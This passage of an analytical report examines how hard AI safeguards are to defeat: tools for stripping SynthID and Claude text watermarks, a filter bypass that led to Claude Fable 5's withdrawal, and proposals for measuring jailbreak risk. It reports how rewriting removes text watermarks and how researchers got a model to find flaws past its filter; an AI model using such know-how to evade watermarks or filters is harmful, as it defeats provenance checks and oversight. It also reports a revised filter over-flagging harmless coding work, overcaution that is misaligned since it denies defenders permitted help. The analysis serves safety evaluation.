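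Goldstein's case for watermarks is persuasive only while removing them stays difficult for most people. Suppose 1,000 people want to hide the origin of a marked picture, and only ten have the skill and patience to remove the mark. The mark then survives in 990 cases. If one of the ten puts a free remover online, 600 of the other 990 people use it, and it works half the time, about 300 more marks disappear. A packaged remover therefore threatens Goldstein's case more than a laboratory demonstration does.

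Feizi's objection is stronger if people treat the absence of a mark as proof that a picture is genuine. Anyone who can remove the mark, or who uses an unmarked generator, can then exploit that trust. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of this false confidence. OpenAI tries to avoid it by having its tool return an inconclusive result when it finds neither a mark nor metadata. If users accept that result, removing a mark hides a picture's origin without making it look authentic.

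SynthID became more important in August 2026, when Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content while keeping the invisible one. *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reports the change. A viewer who sees no label now has to run a check to learn that Google's AI made the picture. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), published in late July, takes a position between Feizi's and Goldstein's, since its full headline adds that the mark "doesn't solve AI misinformation".

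Opening the detector to everyone makes such checks possible, but it also helps people who want to remove the mark. Novices can now find out whether a remover has worked, and so can people who sell removers. Google could restrict access again, but then many people who come across a suspicious picture could not check it.

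## Tools to remove Claude's text watermark

In August 2026, within days of Anthropic announcing that it would watermark Claude's text, several developers released tools that they said could remove the watermark. The most popular one collected more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. The tools' popularity shows that many people disliked the watermark, but it isn't evidence that anyone had removed it. In August there was probably no watermarked Claude text to test the tools on. Anyone can now use Google's detector for SynthID, but Anthropic still limits access to its text detector.

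### Why Anthropic marks Claude's text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The final Code of Practice, which explains how to comply, dates from 10 June, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Anthropic and several other large AI developers signed it in July, and it had about 190 signatories in total. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe.

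The Code's two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, suit images and most other files. Plain text can't carry metadata, because when someone pastes a paragraph into an email, any metadata stays with the original file. The European Commission therefore accepts a watermark alone for plain text, which means that text that loses its watermark has no other mark. The Commission requires a watermark on any plain text longer than 200 tokens, though it concedes that the mark is less reliable at that length than in very long passages.

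The Code allows other ways to recognise such text. A company may keep a log of its model's output for comparison, or look for other traces that the model leaves. Both are optional, and the Commission did not consider the second method mature enough to meet the law's standards.

### What the mark can show

Someone with the watermark key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of a text. According to Anthropic, the mark can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains nothing that identifies the user. A missing mark is even weaker evidence of who wrote a text, because the author may be a person, a different AI model or an older version of Claude.

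Anthropic also says that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite that replaces every word removes it. The company adds that whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated is debatable. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if a second language model did it, the text is still AI-generated and just no longer matches Claude's key.

### The removers of August 2026

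Anthropic first described the watermark on a support page. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reported the plan early on 11 August. The same day, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not yet published detection tools.

Guillaume Meyer, a software entrepreneur in Paris, released his remover within days and said the first version took him about five hours. By 13 August it had more than 4,500 stars, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarizes Bleeping Computer's reporting. Anthropic published its longer explanation of the watermark on 14 August. By 19 August the project had passed 14,000 stars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, which draws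 on Business Insider's reporting.

Other developers were just as quick. Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches people to use AI, said she had built a free remover that runs in a web browser. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said he had built one on the day of the announcement and that an early version gained 8,500 users in a day, a figure Business Insider couldn't verify.

### Whether the removers worked

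SC Media reports that the first removal tools often targeted metadata and hidden characters, neither of which Claude's text watermark uses. The watermark is in the choice of words, so removing it requires substantial rewriting. Some developers, including Meyer, admitted that the rewriting in their tools did not work yet. Meyer's project had thousands of stars before its rewriting worked. The Next Web later described his tool as also rewriting text, but with no guarantee that this removed the watermark.

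The text that the first users ran through the removers probably also had no watermark. On 14 August Anthropic wrote that "future Claude models" would produce watermarked text and that it would add the mark to older models over the coming months. The Next Web gives the start of marking as 2 August, the date from which newly launched models had to comply, but Anthropic is the better source on its own models. If Anthropic's wording was accurate, even a perfect detector would have found no watermark before or after the removers were used.

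The public had no detector for Claude's text watermark. Anthropic's free web page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads the signed metadata attached to files but does not check text.

Testing has since become easier. In early November, four of the 18 models on Anthropic's list had no text watermark. By early December, all 19 models on the list had one. Independent researchers can also apply for access to the detector.

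A fair test would run the detector on each passage before and after using the remover. Suppose the detector finds the watermark in 70 of 100 Claude passages before and 35 after. The remover has then hidden the watermark in 35 of 70 passages, a success rate of 50%. Someone who checked only afterwards might report a success rate of 65%, because the detector found no watermark in 65 of the 100 passages. By that method, even a remover that did nothing would score 30%. The tester should also check that the new text keeps the same meaning, because a tool can easily remove a watermark by ruining the text.

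A tool that rewrites text thoroughly enough probably weakens the watermark, since Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes it. Thibaud Gloaguen, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider, "There will always be ways to remove the watermark." Neither statement shows how often a particular remover succeeds. The best evidence may stay private, because until recognised benchmarks exist, the European Commission lets companies rely on documented internal tests, subject to review by the authorities.

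### Who needed skill

Meyer had founded a company that makes an AI tool for online shops, so he doesn't count as a non-expert. Aneja is a developer, and Ramonov could build a working web tool. Anthropic had disclosed the weakness, so nobody had to discover it.

The press reports don't establish whether a language model wrote any of Meyer's code. Five hours would be quick for a complicated program, but an experienced developer could write a small one in that time without AI. Meyer's remover, like Aloshdenny's SynthID code, therefore can't count as an example of AI helping someone build a bypass.

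Language models probably matter more when people use the removers, because they can do the rewriting in tools that automate it. Users may need no technical skill, since some of the tools run in a browser and a person who can't install one of the others could ask an AI agent to do it.

But text is unusual because anyone who writes well can reword a passage by hand. Most people can therefore manage this bypass without a model, and using one mainly saves them work. If a person can carefully rewrite 500 words an hour, one 1,000-word essay takes two hours, while 100 such essays take 200 hours. Automatic rewriting should therefore be most useful to people who produce text in bulk. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that AI made the most difference on cybercrime forums in schemes that already relied on volume.

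Many people also did not need a remover in August. The existing Claude models apparently produced unmarked text, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. A remover becomes more useful as more developers watermark their models' text, which the Code requires its signatories to do.

The tools could also harm the people who use them. SC Media warns of a supply-chain risk, in which harmful code reaches people through software they trust. Novices are the most exposed because they cannot read the code or tell whether the tool removes the watermark, so a remover that only stole their files could look to them like one that worked.

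### Why stars do not count users

A GitHub star is a bookmark that a user adds with one click. A project's star count can be higher or lower than the number of people who downloaded it. Since Meyer presented his tool partly as a protest against the watermark, some people probably starred it because they agreed with him. Press coverage may have encouraged others to star it out of curiosity.

Stars are an especially poor measure of how many non-experts use a tool, because GitHub is mainly a site for programmers. Someone who pastes text into a remover on a web page may never visit GitHub. The number of people who used the removers could therefore be well below or well above 14,000.

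The other figures don't help much. The Next Web reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, but doesn't give the starting number. If confirmed, Aneja's figure of 8,500 would be closer to a count of users, but most of those people probably never had any watermarked Claude text.

### The case for and against a public detector

Opening Claude's text detector to everyone would involve the same trade-off as with SynthID, since people could use it to identify removers that don't work but also to confirm when one has worked. Konrad Kollnig, who studies technology law at Maastricht University, told Business Insider that once a detector is public, people can check content with it and "can build tools to remove watermarks".

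Feedback from a public detector probably helps novices more than experts, because an expert who understands the published method can estimate without it how much of a watermark is left. An AI agent could also use the detector to check its own attempts at removal. But keeping the detector closed protects sellers of removers that don't work, because their customers can't test them.

The European Commission's Code generally requires companies to provide a detector that the public can use, normally free of charge, if the public may see their AI content. It makes an exception for watermarks in plain text, because they are less reliable and the results could mislead people. Companies may restrict those detectors to verified experts until better methods become standard. Anthropic's limited release fits this exception, and the company says it will widen access over time.

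The Code treats security separately from reliability, and requires good security practice wherever uncontrolled access to a detector could weaken the watermark. It encourages companies to limit how often people can use a detector, but they can't limit checks by researchers, journalists and some other groups. Companies also have to delete submitted text immediately after checking it. Deleting the text protects users' privacy but makes it harder to notice someone using the detector to refine a tool for removing the watermark.

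Another of the Code's rules could make public tests possible without a public detector. Companies must let users download a signed detection result that includes a timestamp and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the text. An approved researcher could publish passages from before and after watermark removal, along with the signed results. Readers could then confirm that the results were genuine without running the detector. They would still have to trust the researcher not to leave out inconvenient passages, unless the researcher had announced the full set in advance.

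### Objections to the mark

Meyer said he was "all for content attribution" but objected to the watermark because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". A detector may find the mark whether Claude wrote a text from scratch or reworked a person's draft. Edwards (2026) says in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that some fiction writers fear for their reputations. Axios gives the example of press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format a press release they wrote themselves.

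Anthropic answers that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses. Suppose Claude changes 50 words of a 1,000-word article, and 65% of its replacements match the key in the simple green-list scheme described earlier. That adds about 7.5 matches to the 500 expected by chance, only half a standard deviation, so the detector would almost certainly miss the watermark. The fear that light proofreading will get a text flagged as machine-written therefore looks exaggerated.

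If Claude instead translates the whole article and its words match at the same rate, the count is 150 above chance, or about 9.5 standard deviations. Someone who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the text into English could therefore get a strongly watermarked article, even though every idea in it is their own. A positive result would be technically correct, since Claude chose the English words, but it would be unfair for a teacher or publisher to treat it as proof that the person didn't write the piece. Meyer's objection is persuasive here.

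Edwards, a specialist in internet law, thinks the people who misread the mark are to blame for such mistakes, because Anthropic has been clear about what it means. Article 50 doesn't require a mark where AI merely assists with standard editing, but Edwards points out that it doesn't forbid one either. She argues that the rule would achieve almost nothing if companies could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated.

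Meyer prefers signed metadata, which can record more about how someone made a file. Edwards likes it too but notes that it disappears when someone copies text into another program. Meyer has identified a real fault in the watermark, but his alternative wouldn't work for most of the text that people share.

Ramonov complains that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors". Edwards partly agrees, expecting ordinary people to accept the marks and unscrupulous people to evade them. But she also expects most people to avoid dubious removal apps, so the watermark would still work in much everyday use. Her forecast is plausible while the removal tools are unfamiliar and come from unknown developers, but it would be less plausible if popular writing apps offered removal as a standard feature.

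### What the law asks of Anthropic

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may also take account of cost, the type of content and the current state of the technology. Edwards concludes that Anthropic isn't in breach just because Meyer's tool exists. Probably no company could comply with a law that required a text watermark nobody could remove.

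The Code is more specific about attacks. Its Measure 3.3, which Edwards quotes, tells signatories to decide which kinds of malicious behaviour are plausible, given the content and the type of mark, and encourages them to update that assessment often. A Commission spokesperson told Business Insider that the threats companies must assess include removal and regeneration of the content. Anthropic therefore has to assess rewriting tools, but it doesn't have to defeat all of them. Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act.

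The Code doesn't settle who is responsible after a successful removal. Slaughter and May gives the example of someone who strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely, even though the AI company used a robust method. The platform that carried the deepfake might be liable, or the company might be if its marking proved inadequate.

### The position of tool makers and users

The AI Act's marking duties apply to AI providers, so Edwards finds nothing in it that Meyer has breached. Dmitri Roussinov, of the University of Strathclyde, also says the Act doesn't expressly ban attempts to remove watermarks, but he adds that if a removal tool uses AI to regenerate the text, its provider may have to mark the new output.

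The Code bars signatories from selling or promoting tools for getting around the marks, but this doesn't bind a developer who hasn't signed. Signatories must also ban their customers from tampering with metadata. That clause doesn't mention watermarks, so it doesn't directly cover a tool that only rewrites plain text.

Lawyers differ on whether Anthropic's terms cover watermark removal tools. Edwards finds no clause that directly applies, but thinks a ban on "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" could be read broadly enough to cover them. Anthropic could then suspend a developer's account or sue for breach of contract, though she doubts it would want the bad publicity. Kollnig says the terms don't appear to prohibit making or sharing such tools. His reading seems more natural, because the clause Edwards quotes is about abuse or disruption of Anthropic's services, while the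 tools work on text those services have already produced.

Users may be in a weaker position than the developers. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's usage policy forbids passing off Claude's output as human work, so someone who removes the mark for that purpose could face consequences. But removing a mark doesn't usually hide anything the user was legally required to disclose. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the EU's disclosure duty for AI text generally covers only published text that informs people about matters of public interest. Even then, the duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

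Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or supply certain tools for gaining unauthorised access to computers or carrying out denial-of-service attacks. Edwards thinks it probably doesn't apply to watermark removers, partly because prosecutors would have to prove intent and partly because ordinary text editors also strip metadata. The offence also seems a poor fit because a person who rewrites text on their own computer isn't breaking into anyone else's. Prosecutors also have to consider the public interest, and Edwards suggests that a developer who made money from a remover would find it harder to claim a public-interest motive.

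China's labelling rules go much further, forbidding anyone to maliciously remove the required marks or supply tools for doing so. The ban has not stopped the trade in these tools, at least for images. In June, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) reported that dozens of removers were on sale on a second-hand trading site, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan. Reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tried several on AI-generated pictures of jewellery. Social media platforms labelled the original pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes but did not label the altered ones.

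An expert who examined the methods said they would not remove a properly hidden watermark. The buyers still fooled the platforms, which relied on quicker checks because inspecting every upload in depth would cost too much. For many buyers, fooling the platforms would have been enough, even with the deeper marks intact. Claude's watermark could fail in the same way if schools and publishers never run the detector.

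Edwards expects removers to affect court cases even if they rarely work. Evidence that someone used one could look like an admission that they had something to hide, but lawyers could also point to the tools to argue that a missing watermark proves nothing.

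## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a filter bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government agreed that researchers at Amazon had got a new model, Claude Fable 5, to do something its cybersecurity filter was meant to block. They disagreed about how much this mattered, and the model was offline for nearly three weeks because of the dispute. Public sources document fairly well what the researchers got from the model and how Anthropic responded. They contain much less about how far the bypass spread, and almost nothing about whether a novice could have used it.

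### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added filters that passed risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing (The Hacker News, 2026).

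*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

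Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

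### Two accounts of the risk

That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow. The company said it had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. At launch, Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

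Officials thought Anthropic had been careless. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as not serious and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's public statements confirm that the company considered the bypass minor and objected to a recall, but they don't address whether Amodei refused to fix it.

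Much of the disagreement arose because Anthropic judged what the researchers had got past the filter, while officials were more concerned with the model behind it. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a small gap in Fable 5's filter could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote in his letter of the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models.

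The order was probably about more than the bypass, so its severity is weak evidence of how serious the bypass was. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards anyway and goes only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's filter was little reason to restrict it. Albergotti reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the White House never raised this concern in their talks about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

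In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department. He didn't say what its tests had found. The order came about a day after Jassy's warning, so officials could have tested the bypass only briefly, though they had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5 before launch. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked for the technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the bypass's severity as "contested".

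### Finding a bypass and reusing it

Finding a bypass can take far more skill than reusing someone else's. A bypass can also be easy to find by accident, yet produce output that only a specialist can use.

Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model and ten of them could find a bypass alone. If one of the ten posts the method and 80% of the other people who want to misuse the model can copy it, about 8,000 people can get the blocked answer. Finding the bypass takes the same skill whatever the answer contains, but the number of potential attackers varies. If the answer is a finished attack, all 8,000 are potential attackers. If it is a list of flaws that only 1% of them can exploit, there are about 80. If another public model already gives everyone the same answer, the bypass adds no attackers.

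Professional researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, but that doesn't show that finding it required their expertise. The public accounts don't include how long they worked or how many attempts failed. Anthropic officials called the bypass relatively simple, so an amateur might have been able to find it too. The earlier testing doesn't settle this, because its main result concerned universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected narrow ones to exist.

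Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the research paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request, and that they needed a manual process with several steps to get their final results. That suggests a novice might have got an answer from the model without knowing what to do next. Forum users and the participants in RAND's hacking trial often got stuck at a similar point. But Moussouris was describing how experts worked, and no public source reports a test of how many novices succeed with the method.

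According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, so could foreign adversaries. This concern gave the government less reason to ask about novices, because a foreign intelligence agency employs people who can find their own bypasses and finish the work by hand. The argument is sensible for skilled adversaries, but it doesn't apply to script kiddies, for whom how hard a bypass is to reuse matters most.

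The public accounts also don't say that a language model helped Amazon's researchers devise the bypass, so the case isn't evidence that AI helps people find one. In a 2026 paper in Nature Communications, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver found that reasoning models could get past other models' refusals with little human input. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and a separate filter like Fable 5's is a different obstacle from a model's own refusals. Still, if AI can search for bypasses, the skill of the first person to find one is an even worse guide to who can get past a safeguard.

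### What the bypass yielded

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

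This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same bypass could have yielded on harder targets. Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Suppose Fable 5 and a weaker model can each find ten out of ten easy flaws, but Fable 5 can find six out of ten hard ones and the weaker model none. A test with only easy flaws would show no difference between them.

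Anthropic responds that the bypass reached only borderline requests. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, meaning that the jailbreak got into this margin but no further. The exploit demonstration is harder to class as minor, because a framework Anthropic published in July lists developing an exploit among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block, even though security professionals do it legitimately. The demonstration may not count as high-risk, since it was short and much weaker models can reproduce it, but it went further than listing bugs.

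Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and CyberScoop reports that they thought other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. The signatories knew a lot about what current models can do, but their number is weaker evidence than it seems because they were relying on other people's descriptions of what Amazon had found. Moussouris, who read the paper at Anthropic's invitation, believed she was the only outside expert who had done so. She thought it described ordinary defensive work by the model rather than a guardrail bypass.

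Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other AI models. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to recall Fable 5, but it doesn't show how much AI as a whole helps a novice.

### How far it spread

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 less than four days after releasing it, which limited the time anyone had to use the bypass. No public account describes an attack that relied on it. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but its statement covers only what people chose to report.

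It is unclear how many people found a way past the filter. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Axios says only that at least five other companies called officials. If several teams found the same method independently within three days, it was easy to find. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's discovery, or had found different methods, the calls are little evidence of how easy it was to find. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker also claimed a separate jailbreak soon after launch, which Anthropic disputed.

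Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and could have searched those records for similar requests. It did not give a count of such requests in either of its two statements on the incident. General descriptions of the bypass method became public while the model was offline, so more people probably knew about it by the time Fable 5 came back, though Anthropic had changed the filter by then.

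### How quickly Anthropic closed it

Withdrawing the model stopped the bypass within about five hours of Lutnick's letter, but it also ended all other use of Fable 5. A targeted fix took longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of the various agencies gradually approved them.

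Anthropic describes the safeguards more favorably, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since a filter can be strong overall and still miss one bypass method. But each comes from a party to the dispute, and neither includes test results.

On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which again suggests that officials cared a great deal about who had access. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He based this decision on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude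 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

The fix took at most 18 days, the time between the order and its withdrawal, and that period also included negotiations and government testing.

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and expects that anyone who still gets past it with that technique will learn nothing detailed enough to help an attack. The figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles other methods. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the filter only redirects the request.

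The redirected request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the fix may make little difference to what a user can obtain in the cases Amazon reported. It would matter more if the same method worked on harder problems that Fable 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't. Amazon's test couldn't rule that out.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure counts against the first prediction, at least for the reported technique, but the second has more support. Anthropic concedes that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no figure for the increase. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while adversaries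 continue working.

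## What laboratories should measure

During the Fable 5 dispute, neither Anthropic nor the US government published an estimate of how many novices could have used the bypass. The main proposals for testing safeguards measure how long skilled testers need to get through, how much a model helps with the harmful task itself, or how serious a given jailbreak is, so they would not have produced that estimate either. A direct estimate would require a trial in which people with different levels of skill try to defeat test safeguards, with and without AI. Developers would also need to record how fast real bypasses spread and how long they take to fix.

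### Bottleneck tasks and uplift reports

After their trial of hacking exercises, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that researchers focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks. A less technical step can be the bottleneck. Most people can reword a watermarked passage by hand, so the harder step is probably finding out whether the watermark is gone. With a jailbreak, the harder step may be using the answer. A trial that tested only the rewording or only the jailbreak could miss most of the difference AI makes.

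RAND's team also wants regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. Such a rule would need to specify the baseline, or developers could pick the comparison that makes their uplift look smallest.

Another proposal is a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. The main weakness of company threat reports is that they describe successes but not how many people tried. The database could help with this, but only if companies also entered failures.

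These recommendations concern attackers below expert level, the right group for this question, but they address attacks on ordinary computer systems. The trial behind them recorded safeguards only as something that slowed participants. Sperisen and colleagues add that future tests should include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Including defenders matters even more in tests of AI safeguards, because the developer of a hosted model can ban an account or change a filter while someone is still trying to get past it.

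### Measuring safeguards by expert effort

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or check the evidence the developer has gathered.

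Developers choose which attackers to consider, so they can include novices, but the principles don't require them to test novices separately. The principles address how to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, and don't cover watermarks. They also set out a procedure, so two companies could both follow it and still produce numbers that can't be compared.

The AI Security Institute's testing produces numbers that can be compared across models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. The effect on novices depends on whether they have to find the jailbreak themselves or can copy a published method.

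### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn test results into an estimate of risk. Paid testers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got past the safeguards after a given number of hours. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). When a tester does something that would have got a real account banned, the developer adds the time a real user would lose to the ban.

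The developer then estimates the yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded model available minus *R* without it.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

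p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q )

Suppose that without safeguards, someone making two requests a day would have a 20% chance of success after 30 days and 60 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days, reaching the same chance takes 120 days. If 50% of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120 days, the share who reach that chance falls tenfold.

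A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy reduces *E*(*r*) almost to zero and undoes this. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the testers continue after release and let them search for published jailbreaks or buy them, so a packaged tool should show up in the results. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this a continuous signal of risk. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough.

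The method is designed to assess the risk from novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. But the developer hires testers for their skill at evading safeguards, so the results set an upper limit on what novices could do. That is sensible for a safety case, which should err towards overestimating risk, though Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious evaluation can end up "crying wolf". How far novices would fall below the limit remains unknown.

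A bigger problem here is that the method treats *a*, the number of attempts, as fixed. The simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. The history of DDoS-for-hire services suggests that the main effect of packaging attacks is to bring in people who would otherwise never have tried, so laboratories need to measure *a* too.

The one-month deadline also depends on the harm taking a novice weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues count only projects longer than two weeks as attempts and leave faster harms as an open question. Removing a watermark takes one step and perhaps a few seconds, so with a month's delay, people could remove the watermark from everything they ran through the tool that month.

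Grading answers matters more than it used to. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reported that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so safety cases should not assume that a jailbroken model is much weaker.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

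A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This baseline has the same drawback as Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models. If five companies' models all give novices the same dangerous help, each company can score a jailbreak of its own model at zero because the other four provide it too, even though that help did not exist before the models did.

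The scale also gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, and a lower score to those that help only novices. This ranking makes sense for a company worried about the worst possible attack, but it doesn't track the number of attackers. A jailbreak that lets 10,000 beginners do what experts already could may add far more attackers than one that saves ten experts a week each. The scores for ease of use and availability partly correct for this, since a public jailbreak that needs no skill scores high on both. But the draft covers only cybersecurity, and it relies on assessors to judge how easy a jailbreak is to use, which a test with novices could measure.

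### A trial with three levels of skill

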